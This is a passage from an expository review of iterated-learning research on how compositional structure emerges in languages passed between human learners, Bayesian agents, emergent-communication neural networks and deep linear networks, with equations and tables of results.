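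The other chains were less tidy, and a language with 12 names for 27 scenes is still ambiguous. Besides penalising ambiguity, the filter narrowed the bottleneck, because a person who inherited 12 names could see at most 12 examples.

The students' native language may be part of the explanation, but it can't be all of it. Kirby and colleagues point out that if the students had just been making the alien language more like their own, both sets of chains should have ended in the same way. Still, university students know that words can have parts, and they could have fallen back on this knowledge once the filter had ruled out the easier solution of using fewer names.

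The grid of scenes also helped. Carr, Smith and colleagues (2016), in *The Cultural Evolution of Structured Languages in an Open‐Ended, Continuous World*, replaced it with randomly drawn triangles, which had no ready-made features such as colour. About six million billion triangles were possible. Without a filter, 48 names shrank to six or seven in three chains and to the single word *mika* in the fourth. With the filter, word parts did not appear. Carr and colleagues therefore suspect that the 2008 result was a special case that depended on the grid. Structure inside the words did appear when participants used the language to communicate, but it was subtler than the word parts for colour, shape and motion.

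### A learner and a partner

The filter stood in for a partner who needs to understand what someone means. In 2015, Kirby, Tamariz, Cornish and Smith replaced it with a real partner, which let them study the need to be learnable separately from the need to be understood.

They began with a mathematical model, which Kirby, in *The evolution of compositionality*, a set of lecture slides, explains. The model uses four two-letter signals for red and blue circles and squares, like the earlier example of topographic similarity, but it lets several meanings share a signal. That gives 256 possible languages, of which only eight are compositional. A simulated learner sees some examples $d$ and picks a language $h$ according to

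$$P(h \mid d) \propto P(d \mid h)\,P(h)$$

$P(d \mid h)$ is high if the language predicts the examples well. $P(h)$ is high if the language is simple, which the researchers measure by the length of its description. A language with one signal for everything has the shortest description. A compositional language has a longer one, and a holistic language has the longest because it needs a separate entry for each meaning.

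The researchers then repeated the simulation with people, who learned a small holistic language. The model and the experiment gave the same three results.

| Do new learners take over the language? | Do people communicate with it? | What the language becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Degenerate: one signal, or very few, for everything |
| No | Yes | Holistic |
| Yes | Yes | Compositional |

A pair who keep talking to each other have already memorised the arbitrary names, so it doesn't matter to them that a stranger would find these names hard to learn. New learners who never need to be understood can lose distinctions between meanings. When a language must be both learned by newcomers and used to communicate, the simplest one that still distinguishes the meanings is compositional. Smith (2018), in *How Culture and Biology Interact to Shape Language and the Language Faculty*, reports that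 Beckner and colleagues confirmed the compositional result in a larger replication.

The claim that structure needs new generations has not held up as well. Raviv, Meyer and Lev-Ari (2019) found that compositional languages emerged within a single generation when groups of four people communicated in changing pairs. Smith reports that the 2015 model can also produce compositional languages without new learners, if the simulated partners have seen little of the language beforehand or if only their last few exchanges affect what they do. Winters and colleagues then found that people who had barely learned a language before using it also made it simpler as they talked. So the language has to be easy for someone to learn, but that can be a partner who doesn't know it well.

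In other experiments the structure didn't last. Kempe, Gauvrit and colleagues (2021), in *Amount of Learning and Signal Stability Modulate Emergence of Structure and Iconicity*, replaced typed syllables with unfamiliar sequences of two sounds or two visual signals. Over ten generations, the languages became more compositional and then less so. Kempe and colleagues think that learners need stable building blocks before they can attach meanings to them, and that these had not yet formed. Letters and syllables provide such blocks from the start, so the typed experiments may make structure seem to emerge more easily than it does.

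### Giving a sender new receivers

In most emergent language experiments, the same two agents train together throughout, and no other agent ever has to learn their code.

Li and Bowling (2019), in *Ease-of-Teaching and Language Structure from Emergent Communication*, first checked whether networks, like people, learn regular codes more easily. They wrote a perfectly compositional code for 32 objects (eight colours and four shapes) and made 100 scrambled versions by shuffling which message went with which object. New receivers learned the compositional code much faster.

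They then trained a sender in a signalling game with a series of 50 receivers, replacing the receiver with an untrained one every 6,000 training steps. In the comparison condition, the sender kept the same receiver for all 300,000 steps. They ran each condition 1,000 times. Pairs in both conditions ended up winning about 97% of rounds. With new receivers, topographic similarity rose to 0.59 and the code became steadily easier to teach, whereas with a single receiver, similarity fell to 0.51 and the code became harder to teach.

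The difference is reliable but small, and it shrank when receivers were replaced more gradually. With ten receivers replaced one at a time, similarity stayed around 0.56, but it reached 0.59 again when all ten were replaced at once. Li and Bowling had expected a varied population to help. Their explanation is that a sudden change makes the sender less settled in its choice of messages, so it tries others, while one newcomer among ten hardly changes the average reward.

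In this experiment the sender never had to learn the code from anyone. It kept its weights throughout, so it could continue using any odd message it had settled on.

### A generation of networks, step by step

Ren, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Compositional Languages Emerge in a Neural Iterated Learning Model*, replaced the sender too. Their agents talked about 64 objects, each with two features of eight values. At the start of every generation the researchers discarded both networks and created untrained ones, which then went through three phases:

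1. **Learning.** The new sender trains on pairs of objects and messages that the previous sender produced. This is ordinary supervised training, in which the sender sees the correct message for each object. The new receiver then learns by playing the signalling game with this sender and adjusting its weights when it picks the right object.
2. **Interaction.** Both agents play the game together and both adjust their weights when they succeed, for 4,000 rounds in the main runs. A message that stands for several objects often leads to a wrong choice, so this phase weeds out ambiguity. It does the job that the filter and the partner did in the human experiments.
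3. **Transmission.** The researchers show the sender the objects, record its messages, and keep the pairs as training material for the next generation.

The process ran for 80 generations, and its success depended on networks learning regular patterns before exceptions. When Ren and colleagues trained a new sender on an irregular code, the sender's messages were at first more regular than the code. With more training, the sender learned the irregularities, and its similarity score fell back to that of the code. A regular code gives similar objects similar messages, so what the network learns about one object helps with the others, while each exception has to be learned separately.

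A sender whose training stops early therefore passes on a slightly more regular code than it received, and the next sender starts from that code. Ending training before a learner has mastered everything it was shown creates a limit called a learning bottleneck. The table gives averages over the last ten generations.

| Rounds of training on the previous sender's messages | Share of games won | Topographic similarity |
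|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 200 | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| 400 | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| 2,000 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| 8,000 | 0.95 | 0.84 |

With 100 rounds, almost nothing passes from one generation to the next, and with 8,000 the sender copies most of the old code's faults. The score is still high at 8,000, though, so the method doesn't need a precise stopping point.

The researchers also tested which of the two agents had to be new. They held back some objects during training and then checked how often the agents won with them. In every condition, the agents won at least 94% of games with the training objects.

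| Agents replaced each generation | Won with 8 objects held back | Won with 32 objects held back |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 14% | 10% |
| Receiver only | 9% | 12% |
| Sender only | 60% | 21% |
| Both | 85% | 56% |

Replacing only the receiver, as Li and Bowling had done, did not help with new objects. With 8 objects held back, most of the gain came from senders that had to learn the code from examples. With 32 held back, new senders alone helped only a little, and most of the gain appeared only when the receivers were new too.

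The networks' bottleneck differs from the one in the 2008 human experiment, which hid half of the objects from new learners. In Ren and colleagues' main runs, new senders could see the whole code but had too little time to master it. Kempe and colleagues point out that human studies vary in the same way. The 2015 experiment showed people the entire language and relied on their limited memory. Several versions of the bottleneck lead to regular languages, but it isn't safe to treat them as one cause.

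Later researchers changed what a new sender has to copy. In *A Compressive-Expressive Communication Framework for Compositional Representations*, Elberg, del Rio and colleagues (2025) trained a sender to describe a picture and a receiver to redraw it. A new sender only has to send a message from which the old receiver draws the same picture, not copy the old message, so it can find a different code. They also rewarded receivers for good drawings after each symbol and senders for keeping their messages different from one another. On two sets of images, the system drew more accurately and had higher topographic similarity than earlier methods. Because the training rewards varied messages directly, these results are better evidence about how to build such codes than about why people have them.

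### Meanings that come up often

In all these experiments, the meanings came up about equally often. In real languages a few meanings are extremely common, and the words for them are often irregular. The common English verb *be* has irregular forms such as *am*, *are* and *were*, while the rarer verb *research* has the regular past tense *researched*.

De Ponte, Gaines-White and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving language compositionality in a frequency-structured meaning space*, tested whether iterated learning produces this pattern. In their simulation, a meaning is a list of 16 yes-or-no properties, which gives 65,536 meanings, and a signal is a string of 16 ones and zeros. Each pupil sees 320 meanings with its tutor's signals. It also practises alone on other meanings by turning each one into a signal and trying to recover the meaning from it. Recovering the right meaning is harder when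 two meanings share a signal, so this practice discourages ambiguity even without a partner. The pupil then tutors the next one.

When all meanings were equally common, the languages became almost perfectly compositional, unambiguous and stable within about 20 generations. When a few meanings were much more common than the rest, in line with Zipf's law, the languages still became regular overall in about 30 generations, but the signals for the most common meanings took much longer. The most common meaning accounts for roughly 9% of all examples, so a pupil sees it about 27 times in 320 draws and can memorise even an irregular signal for it. About one pupil in 36 sees the thousandth most common meaning, so its signal can survive only if pupils can work it out from other signals.

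The simulation only partly reproduces the contrast in English between *to be*, which is common and irregular, and *to research*, which is rarer and regular. Frequent use delayed regularity, but even the most common meanings became nearly regular by the end of 50 generations.

By contrast, no stable language developed when De Ponte and colleagues made some properties, rather than some whole meanings, more common than others. The most common property appeared in half of the examples, the next in a quarter, the next in a sixth, and the last in about one in 32. Pupils learned reliable signals for the few most common properties but almost never reproduced the tutor's full language. De Ponte and colleagues conclude that differences in frequency help structure emerge only when they apply to units that learners can take in whole.

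The setup suggests a simpler explanation. Training examples had fewer than two of the 16 properties present on average, and the rarest property appeared only about ten times. The researchers measured stability over all 65,536 meanings, which have eight properties present on average, so they tested the pupils mostly on combinations unlike those in training. They also counted a signal as correct only if all 16 symbols matched. A test on the kinds of meanings the pupils had seen might have shown a more stable language.

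### From a learning preference to a universal

Passing on a language can also shape the meanings of single words. Quantifiers are words and phrases such as *every*, *few* and *more than three*. If more than three people ride a heavy bike to work, then more than three people ride a bike to work, so the statement stays true when "ride a heavy bike" is broadened to "ride a bike". *Few* works the other way round, because if few people ride a bike to work, then few ride a heavy one. Linguists call both kinds of quantifier monotone. *An even number of* is not monotone, since adding or removing one cyclist can make a true statement false. In 1981 Barwise and Cooper proposed that simple quantifier words in every language are monotone or combine monotone meanings, as *exactly three* combines *at least three* and *at most three*.

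Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik (2026), in *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals*, argue that monotone words are common because they are easier to learn. In an earlier experiment, they trained networks on pairs of made-up words, one meaning *at least 4*, which is monotone, and the other *at least 6 or at most 2*, which is not. The networks saw a situation, judged whether a sentence with the word was true, and then received the correct answer. Over thirty runs, they regularly learned the monotone word first. The same held for *at most 3*.

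But a preference in one learner doesn't explain why whole languages have the property. In 2021, Carcassi, Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik simulated 300 generations of ten small networks each, a study also described in the 2026 book. The first generation started with random quantifiers, which are almost never close to monotone. Each later network learned from a parent's judgements about a limited number of situations, then made judgements for its own children to learn from. No child copied its parent perfectly, and the errors tended towards quantifiers that are easier for networks to learn. On a scale where 1 means fully monotone and *an even number of* scores 0.001, the quantifiers' scores rose to nearly 1. This happened in many, but not all, of the settings tested for how much data each child saw and how many times it trained on that data.

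People seem to share this preference. In a large experiment by Ramotowska and colleagues (2026), adults learned a new word for *at least 3* better than one for *between 3 and 6* or *an even number*. Already speaking languages full of monotone quantifiers may have helped them, but the advantage also held for people who had matched the new word to the wrong familiar one. Simplicity is another possible explanation. Van de Pol and colleagues found that monotone quantifiers have shorter descriptions on average, although a quantifier's ease of learning predicted its monotonicity better than its description length did.

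The simulation left out communication. A word that is true of every situation counts as monotone and is very easy to learn, but it is useless, much like the single word *mika* for all triangles. So a high score does not by itself mean that the networks developed useful words like *more than three*. Gierasimczuk and colleagues (2023) simulated agents using quantity words in a communication game. Monotone words emerged, but words for an unbroken range, such as *between three and six*, tended to dominate.

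## Why does repeated learning keep some patterns and lose others?

Students, neural networks and simulated pupils all tended to make irregular languages more regular as they passed them on. These experiments can't easily separate the learners' own biases from the effect of transmission, because nobody knows exactly which biases a student or a network starts with. Kirby (2017), in *Culture and biology in the origins of linguistic structure*, takes seriously the objection that the learning programs simply had compositionality built in. Researchers can answer this objection with mathematical models, in which they specify the learners' biases themselves.

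### Learners with explicit expectations

Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, assumed that each learner follows Bayes' rule, the formula in the 2015 model of Kirby and colleagues. The prior, $P(h)$, is the probability a learner gives a language before seeing any examples, and the posterior, $P(h \mid d)$, is the probability after seeing them. Griffiths and Kalish suggest reading the prior as the amount of evidence a learner would need before adopting a language. The prior need not be innate or specific to language, and it includes the effects of limited working memory and habits of thought from other domains.

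The learner still has to choose a language. Suppose learners sample, which means that they pick each language with its posterior probability, so a language with a posterior of 70% gets picked 70% of the time. If the languages of one generation already follow the prior, so will those of the next:

$$\sum_{d} P(h \mid d) \sum_{h'} P(d \mid h')\,P(h') = \sum_{d} P(h \mid d)\,P(d) = P(h)$$

The inner sum is the probability of hearing the examples $d$ from a speaker whose language was drawn from the prior. Averaging the learner's choice of language over those examples gives back the prior. Griffiths and Kalish showed that a chain of learners moves towards the prior from any starting language, as long as learners can eventually get from any language to any other. The influence of the starting language fades because it enters the chain only once, while the prior affects every generation.

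They illustrate this with two languages, A and B, that each have one word. Suppose the languages agree on half of all objects, speakers make a mistake 5% of the time, each learner hears about one object, and learners give A a prior of 0.6. If the first person speaks B, their formulas give the next three learners probabilities of 0.36, 0.50 and 0.56 of speaking A, and the fifth learner a probability of 0.59. If the first person speaks A, the fifth learner's probability is 0.60. If each learner heard more examples, the probability would approach the prior of 0.6 more slowly but would still end there.

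This result fits poorly with the idea of a bottleneck. The number of examples each learner saw mattered a great deal in the earlier simulations, but here it has no effect on the final languages.

### Learners who always pick the likeliest language

Dowman, Kirby and Griffiths, in *Innateness and Culture in the Evolution of Language*, explain the puzzle by how learners choose a language. A learner who maximises always picks the language with the highest posterior probability. In the two-language example, half of the objects give no evidence about which language is in use, and in those cases a maximiser always picks A. By the formula of Griffiths and Kalish, A then ends up with a probability of 0.95 instead of 0.6. The result is the same for any prior between 0.5 and 0.95, so a weak preference for A has the same long-run effect as a strong one. The result depends instead on how much the languages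 overlap and how often speakers make mistakes.

Dowman and colleagues applied this to regularity. If four verbs each take one of four past-tense endings, there are 256 possible languages. Their learners had only a weak preference for using the same ending for every verb. The table adds up the paper's figures over all the languages of each kind.

| Endings of the four verbs | Number of languages | Share in the prior | Final share, 10 examples per learner | Final share, 3 examples per learner |
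|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the same | 4 | 2% | 58% | 84% |
| Three the same, one different | 48 | 21% | 36% | 16% |
| Two pairs | 36 | 15% | 2% | 0% |
| One pair, two others different | 144 | 53% | 5% | 0.5% |
| All different | 24 | 8% | 0.1% | 0% |

The four completely regular languages have 2% of the prior probability, but repeated transmission raises their share to 84% when learners see three examples. Transmission amplifies the bias toward regularity more when learners see fewer examples. In the model, common meanings also stay irregular more often than rare ones, as common verbs do in English.

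Learners still need some preference for repeated learning to favor particular languages. When Dowman and colleagues gave every language the same prior, none did clearly better than the others. Kirby similarly concludes from the 2007 version of this work that the existence of a bias matters but its strength makes no difference.

Griffiths and Kalish ran a similar test for compositionality, with four meanings and four signals. Four of the languages were compositional and 256 were holistic. The compositional languages appeared often in chains of samplers when they shared half of the prior probability, but rarely when they shared 1%, however many examples learners saw. Maximisers with that 1% prior never chose them, because every compositional language had a holistic twin that made identical predictions and had a slightly higher prior. So repeated learning alone does not produce compositional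 languages. Learners must also find them easier than the alternatives, as they did in the 2015 model because they preferred short descriptions.

### Which kind of learner are people?

It isn't clear whether people sample or maximise. Griffiths and Kalish point out that people often match probabilities in learning experiments, as samplers do. They also note that training a neural network can be seen as a kind of maximising, which suggests that neural agents should amplify their biases.

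Experiments with people support the idea that chains reveal the learners' biases. In *Iterated Learning*, Kalish, Griffiths and Lewandowsky (2007) had people learn how one quantity depends on another and pass their answers on to the next learner, and the chains settled on the relationships expected from the learners' biases. In two experiments in *Language learning, language use and the evolution of linguistic variation*, adults learned a small artificial language with unpredictable variation. Each learner had only a weak tendency to remove this variation, but by the end of the chains it was gone.

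When a bias that is barely visible in one learner shapes the language over many generations, it looks as if repeated learning has amplified a weak prior. But learners who sample a language from their posterior could produce the same result with a strong prior, because plenty of evidence can hide the prior's effect on any one learner. To tell the two explanations apart, one would have to know the prior from another source, or vary the number of examples and see whether the final language changes.

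Kirby describes an experiment by Tamariz and Kirby that varied the need for memory. Participants worked in chains, each copying an abstract drawing made by the previous person. In one condition the drawing stayed in view, and in the other the experimenters removed it as soon as copying began. Both sets of drawings changed along the chains, but only those copied from memory became simpler, as measured by how far a computer could compress the image files. Copying errors alone were therefore not enough to simplify the drawings; participants had to reproduce them from memory.

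If chains amplify weak biases, there is little evolutionary pressure for strong ones. Thompson, Kirby and Smith simulated populations in which learners inherited their priors genetically and did better when their language matched that of others. One population began with learners who could acquire only one type of language, and another with learners who had no preference. In both, nearly everyone ended up speaking the same type, with only a very weak innate preference for it. When a weak bias produces the same languages as a strong one, natural selection doesn't favor the strong one, and mutations weaken it. So a property that every language has may come from only a slight innate preference.

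These conclusions depend on the modelling choices. Kirby notes that researchers have since varied population size and the structure of the meanings, and that in most of these models the prior influences the final languages, which do not mirror it exactly.

### Too few examples or too little time

The limited number of examples in the verb model is a transmission bottleneck. A regular ending survives if the learner hears it on any one verb, but an irregular ending survives only if the learner hears that exact verb. So the patterns that survive are those a learner can reconstruct from the other examples.

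With a learning bottleneck, as in the main runs of Ren and colleagues, the learner sees every irregular form but doesn't have time to learn everything, so only the patterns it learns quickly are passed on.

Bayesian models don't include training time, so they can't predict which patterns a learner acquires first. In *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks*, Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2026) worked out this order for networks simple enough to solve exactly.

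A linear network only multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the results. A shallow one has a single set of weights between input and output, while a deep one has one or more hidden layers in between. A single set of weights can compute anything a deep linear network can, but Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018) showed in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* that hidden layers change how the network learns.

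The analysis splits a language into modes. Each mode links a group of meaning features to a group of signal features, and a number gives the strength of the link. Saxe and colleagues give the example of a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. One mode separates animals from plants and links the animals to moving and the plants to having roots. A weaker mode separates the canary from the salmon and links the canary to flying and the salmon to swimming. The modes add up to the whole mapping, and training changes only their strengths.

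In a shallow network, the strength of a mode after generation $G$ has trained for a time $t$ is

$$\pi_G = \pi_{G-1}\left(1 - e^{-\delta t}\right) + \pi_0\, e^{-\delta t}$$

Here $\pi_{G-1}$ is the strength the previous generation reached, which is the new learner's target, and $\pi_0$ is the tiny strength every network starts with. The input value $\delta$ measures how prominent the pattern is among the meanings. Time is in units set by the learning rate. Learning speed depends only on $\delta$, so a weak link and a strong link with the same input value grow at the same relative rate.

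In a network with one hidden layer, the formula is

$$\pi_G = \frac{\pi_{G-1}}{1 - \left(1 - \pi_{G-1}/\pi_0\right) e^{-2\lambda_G t}}, \qquad \lambda_G = \delta\,\pi_{G-1}$$

Now the speed $\lambda_G$ also depends on the strength of the link, because the network adjusts each set of weights in proportion to the size of the other. Both sets start near zero, so a mode grows very slowly at first, then faster and faster until it levels off. Strong modes get through this slow start sooner.

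### Eight objects over six generations

Jarvis and colleagues test the equations on a small language that combines compositional and holistic parts. The language describes eight objects, one for each combination of three two-valued features, say colour, shape and movement. Each object's signal contains words for its colour and shape and a name unique to that object, but no word for its movement. The network's input also includes a tag unique to each object, so the network could learn every signal by rote.

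In this language, the colour and shape modes each have strength 0.775 and input value 2.5. The movement mode has the same input value but a strength of 0.447, because movement shows up only in the names. Five further modes tie individual objects to their names in ways that no single feature explains, and each has strength 0.577 and input value 1.5. A mode's learning speed is its strength times its input value, which is 1.94 for colour and shape, 1.12 for movement and 0.87 for the name modes. The name modes are therefore learned last, although they are stronger than the movement mode.

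Suppose the starting strength is 0.001 and the training time is 4. In the first generation, the colour and shape modes reach half their strength at time 1.7, the movement mode at 2.7 and the name modes at 3.7, so training stops while the names are only partly learned. The next learner copies these weakened names. Weaker targets take longer to learn, so the halfway point for the names moves to 5.3, after training has ended, and in the third generation to about 20. The table gives the strengths from the equations alongside those for a shallow network with a training time of 1.

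| Network and mode | Original language | After generation 1 | Generation 2 | Generation 3 | Generation 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep: colour, shape | 0.775 | 0.774 | 0.774 | 0.774 | 0.774 |
| Deep: movement | 0.447 | 0.423 | 0.388 | 0.333 | 0.004 |
| Deep: names | 0.577 | 0.369 | 0.068 | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| Shallow: colour, shape | 0.775 | 0.711 | 0.653 | 0.599 | 0.464 |
| Shallow: movement | 0.447 | 0.411 | 0.377 | 0.346 | 0.268 |
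| Shallow: names | 0.577 | 0.449 | 0.349 | 0.271 | 0.128 |

After three generations, the deep network has lost the arbitrary part of the names but kept all three features, so it still has a different signal for every object. By the sixth, it has lost movement too. Objects that differ only in movement now share a signal, which leaves four signals for eight objects. Nothing in the model requires a learner to be understood, so how much survives depends only on the stopping time. Jarvis and colleagues treat this as a choice of which modes to maintain. In the experiments with people and neural agents, a filter or a partner limited the loss instead.

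The shallow network loses part of every pattern. Colour, shape and movement have the same input value, so they all shrink by 8% per generation, and no choice of stopping time can separate them. The names fade faster, however. With a training time of 4, the shallow network could remove 99% of their strength while losing only about 8% of colour and shape, but this would take about 1,900 generations.

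Jarvis and colleagues compare the shallow network with the Bayesian learners because its language eventually collapses to the tiny random weights that every learner starts with, which act as a prior. They describe the deep network's language as stable, but in the worked example it is stable only for a limited period. The colour mode loses about 0.0001 in the first generation and slightly more in each generation after that, and iterating the equation gives a collapse after roughly 500 generations. Longer training postpones the collapse enormously, but with any fixed stopping time, depth delays it without ruling it out.

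### Why depth and several generations help

Two theorems generalize the argument. According to one, modes are easiest to separate when the network has about $1 - 2\ln \pi_0$ layers, where $\pi_0$ is a mode's starting strength. For a starting strength of 0.001, that is 15 layers. Early learning is slower at this depth than at any other, so a slow mode is still near zero when a fast one has finished learning.

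According to the other theorem, only several generations of learners, not one well-timed stop, can guarantee the removal of the unwanted modes and no others. In the worked example, when the colour mode reaches 99% of its strength in the first generation, at a time of about 2.9, the movement mode has reached 60% and the name modes 21%. No stopping time gives a learner all of the colours and none of the names. Several generations widen the gap because each one weakens the slow modes, which makes them even slower.

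The deep network's way of learning resembles that of children. Saxe and colleagues derived three patterns that psychologists have reported in children and that shallow linear networks lack:

- **Sudden progress.** Children may seem stuck for a long time and then grasp a concept quickly. A mode likewise stays near zero before rising steeply.
- **Broad distinctions before fine ones.** Children tell animals from plants before they tell kinds of animals apart. In a hierarchy of concepts, the broad distinctions have the strongest modes.
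- **Temporary false beliefs.** Children may say that worms have bones, which nobody has taught them. A network that has learned about animals in general but not yet about fish goes through a phase of predicting that a salmon can fly.

The false beliefs change the language. A child who has just learned *nicest* may say *goodest*, and usually corrects the mistake later. If learning stops before then and the next learner copies the mistake, it becomes part of the language. The comparison with children is only qualitative, since neither team fitted the equations to the ages at which children learn particular words.

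### What the exact solution leaves out

The equations hold for linear networks that start from small weights and see the entire language. The patterns among the meanings must also line up with the patterns that link meanings to signals. *On The Specialization of Neural Modules* (2024), an earlier paper by the same team, explains this condition. The signals are continuous numbers because sampling discrete symbols could change the modes. Most agents in emergent language research are nonlinear and send discrete symbols, so the results are only a guide to how they behave.

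The model also has no transmission bottleneck. Jarvis and colleagues expect that adding one would favour the same patterns, because a learner can work out words for three independent features from as few as three examples but has to see each name individually. They have not combined the two bottlenecks in one model.

No learner in the chain can invent a signal. The words for colour and shape were there from the start, and the chain only removed what surrounded them. Jarvis and colleagues say their results strongly support iterated learning as the cause of compositional language. The model is good evidence that repeated learning can preserve compositional structure, but it isn't evidence of where that structure comes from. The 2008 experiment with alien names addressed that question more directly. The team also contrasts its stable outcome with model collapse, the decline of generative models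 trained on other models' output.

Another weakness is that repeated learning changes the signals but never the meanings, so the tags that identify individual objects remain. In the worked example, the network gets 60% of each colour word from these tags and 40% from the colour itself, so it would produce the right word at less than half strength for an object with an unfamiliar tag. Jarvis and colleagues prove that this problem shrinks as the number of features grows. With the same tags but ten features instead of three, and so 1,024 objects, the tags' share falls to about 1%. A learner with many things to talk about is pushed towards the features because memorising each object is no longer worthwhile.

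## Does compositional structure help neural networks as it helps people?

Repeated learning can make a language more structured only if learners find structured languages easier to learn. Most chain experiments with people support this condition indirectly, since the languages' structure and the learners' accuracy rose together over the generations. But in a 2012 experiment by Berdicevskis, the languages became more compositional without becoming easier to reproduce. Raviv, de Heer Kloots and Meyer tested the link directly in *What makes a language easy to learn?* (2021) by teaching people languages with different amounts of structure.

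Groups of four or eight people had invented the ten languages in an earlier game. Each language had labels for 23 scenes in which one of four shapes moved in some direction. The researchers measured structure by topographic similarity, which ranged from 0.07 to about 0.85. In the least structured languages, labels for the same shape had nothing in common. In the most structured ones, one part of the label gave the shape and another the direction, for example *o* for up, *i* for right and *oi* for up and to the right.

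A hundred Dutch-speaking adults each learned one language. They studied the labels, matched them to scenes and typed them with feedback, encountering each label nine times. Then they typed all 23 labels from memory and made up labels for 13 new scenes.

People found the most structured languages easiest to learn, but a little structure didn't help. They recalled the fewest labels exactly when the structure score was about 0.36, fewer even than with almost no structure. The researchers had planned to count only exact matches, but came to think this too crude because many answers were only one letter off. When they gave credit for near misses, recall was lowest at 0.18 and improved faster and faster as structure increased from there. Perhaps people learning a half-structured language have to learn both the rules and the exceptions.

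People who had learned a structured language also extended it to new scenes more systematically, and different people tended to make up similar labels. In another experiment, reported in *Systematic languages are easier to learn*, 80 English speakers made fewer errors with more systematic languages.

### Agents that cope with an untidy code

At first, neural agents did not seem to need compositional structure. In *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages*, Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2020) had a sender describe an object with two to four features, each with 4 to 100 possible values. The receiver had to identify every value from the message. The agents trained on 90% of the objects and were tested on the rest, which combined familiar values in new ways. The researchers varied the number of objects, the message length and the vocabulary, usually with ten runs per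 setting. They analysed only the runs in which the agents got over 99.9% of the training objects right.

Success with new combinations depended mostly on how many objects there were (a correlation of 0.86). With two features of ten values each, the agents got none of the new objects right. Larger worlds supplied more training data, but that was not the whole reason. When the researchers drew 10,000 training objects from worlds with 100, 140 and 200 values per feature, accuracy on new combinations fell from 93% to 67% to 23%. In the larger worlds, the agents saw each value with a smaller share of the others, so they had less evidence that the features were separate. Failures in tiny worlds, such as the 64 objects of Kottur and colleagues, may therefore be weak evidence of what networks can do.

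To find out whether the successful languages were compositional, the researchers used topographic similarity and two new measures. Positional disentanglement is high when each position in the message is about one feature only:

$$\text{posdis} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{j=1}^{L}\frac{I(s_j;a_1^j)-I(s_j;a_2^j)}{H(s_j)}$$

$L$ is the message length and $s_j$ is the symbol in position $j$. $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. $a_1^j$ and $a_2^j$ are the two features with the highest mutual information with $s_j$. $H(s_j)$ is the entropy, which measures how much the symbol varies. Bag-of-symbols disentanglement applies the same formula to the number of times each symbol occurs in the message, regardless of position, so *cats and dogs* is equivalent to *dogs and cats*.

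Only 4 of 141 settings showed a significant correlation between any of the compositionality measures and success on new combinations. In one setting, agents that got more than 98% of new objects right had languages with topographic similarities from 0.11 to 0.64. But agents usually succeeded when their languages had high positional disentanglement. Among agents whose languages scored above 0.5 on it, 90% got more than 80% of the new objects right.

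Chaabouni and colleagues examined two languages that both handled over 99% of new combinations. One had a positional disentanglement of 0.70 and the other 0.05. They kept one symbol of each three-symbol message, took the other two from random messages, and checked how often the receiver still got each feature right.

| Symbol kept | Tidier language: feature 1 | Tidier language: feature 2 | Entangled language: feature 1 | Entangled language: feature 2 |
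|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1% | 3% | 4% | 5% |
| Second | 1% | 68% | 4% | 4% |
| Third | 89% | 1% | 8% | 5% |

In the tidier language, the third symbol nearly always identified feature 1 and the second usually identified feature 2. The first symbol resolved the remaining ambiguity, so the receiver made no mistakes. In the entangled language, no symbol meant much by itself.

Compositional structure did help new receivers. The researchers froze senders whose languages worked well on new objects and trained new receivers to understand them. With receivers of the original design, topographic similarity had a correlation of 0.87 with learning speed and 0.79 with accuracy on new combinations. The correlations were weaker but still positive for receivers that were much smaller or had a different design. Structure probably mattered less to the original receivers because they had trained with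 the senders, so each could adapt to the other's oddities. Chaabouni and colleagues conclude that the need to describe new things doesn't produce compositional languages, but that such a language survives more easily if it happens to arise. Periodic resets rely on the same advantage.

### A regular language with a low score

Conklin and Smith replied in *Compositionality with Variation Reliably Emerges in Neural Networks* that the measures wrongly count variation as a lack of structure. Human languages have synonyms, words with several meanings and flexible word order, and people still combine the parts of these languages freely.

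The effect shows up even in the four-object language used earlier to explain topographic similarity. Suppose *b* means blue, *c* means circle and *d* means square, but red has two interchangeable symbols, *a* and *e*. A speaker might say:

| Object | Message |
|---|---|
| red circle | ac |
| red square | ed |
| blue circle | bc |
| blue square | bd |

If the red square were *ad*, topographic similarity would be 1. The synonym in *ed* changes only one of the six distances, since *ac* and *ed* differ in two letters instead of one, but it lowers the score to 0.71. It also lowers positional disentanglement from 1 to 0.67. The language still works as well as before. Someone who has heard only *ed*, *bc* and *bd* can call a red circle *ec*, and anyone who knows the language will understand. Free word order has a similar effect. If the red square were *da*, it would share a letter with *ac* but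 still be two edits away.

Conklin and Smith measure such variation directly. For synonyms, they take the entropy of the symbols used for one part of a meaning and divide it by the highest possible value. In the example, red is split evenly between two of five symbols, which gives $1/\log_2 5 \approx 0.43$. The other three parts score 0, so the language averages 0.11. A score of 0 means no synonyms, and 1 means that any symbol can stand for anything. They have similar measures for words with several meanings, for free word order, and for entanglement, where one stretch of the message expresses two things, as *went* expresses going and the past.

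Their agents described 15,625 simple sentences, each with a subject, a verb and an object, in messages of up to six letters. In every run the agents handled ordinary new sentences well, although on average their languages were about halfway between perfectly regular and random. *Information Structure in Mappings*, Conklin's thesis, also reports scores for a perfectly regular language that the researchers wrote, which had a topographic similarity of only 0.62. The small networks reached 0.21, about a third of that.

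Early in training, the more regular languages did better on a hard test with unfamiliar kinds of sentences, but the link later faded. Conklin and Smith think that a language has to be regular enough to extend to new meanings, and that further regularity adds little. This would explain why Chaabouni and colleagues found almost no correlation, since they kept only the runs in which the agents had mastered their training objects.

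The reply is less convincing about whether all these languages are compositional, because Conklin and Smith treat success on new combinations as the sign of compositionality. By that standard, any code that generalises is compositional, including the entangled one above. Chaabouni and colleagues take success to show that a code works, but not how. Synonyms can't explain the entangled language, since a listener who catches only *e* in the example still knows that the object is red. Conklin and Smith accept that a language would not be compositional if every position expressed every part of the meaning. Their largest networks averaged 0.80 on entanglement, where 1 represents that case.

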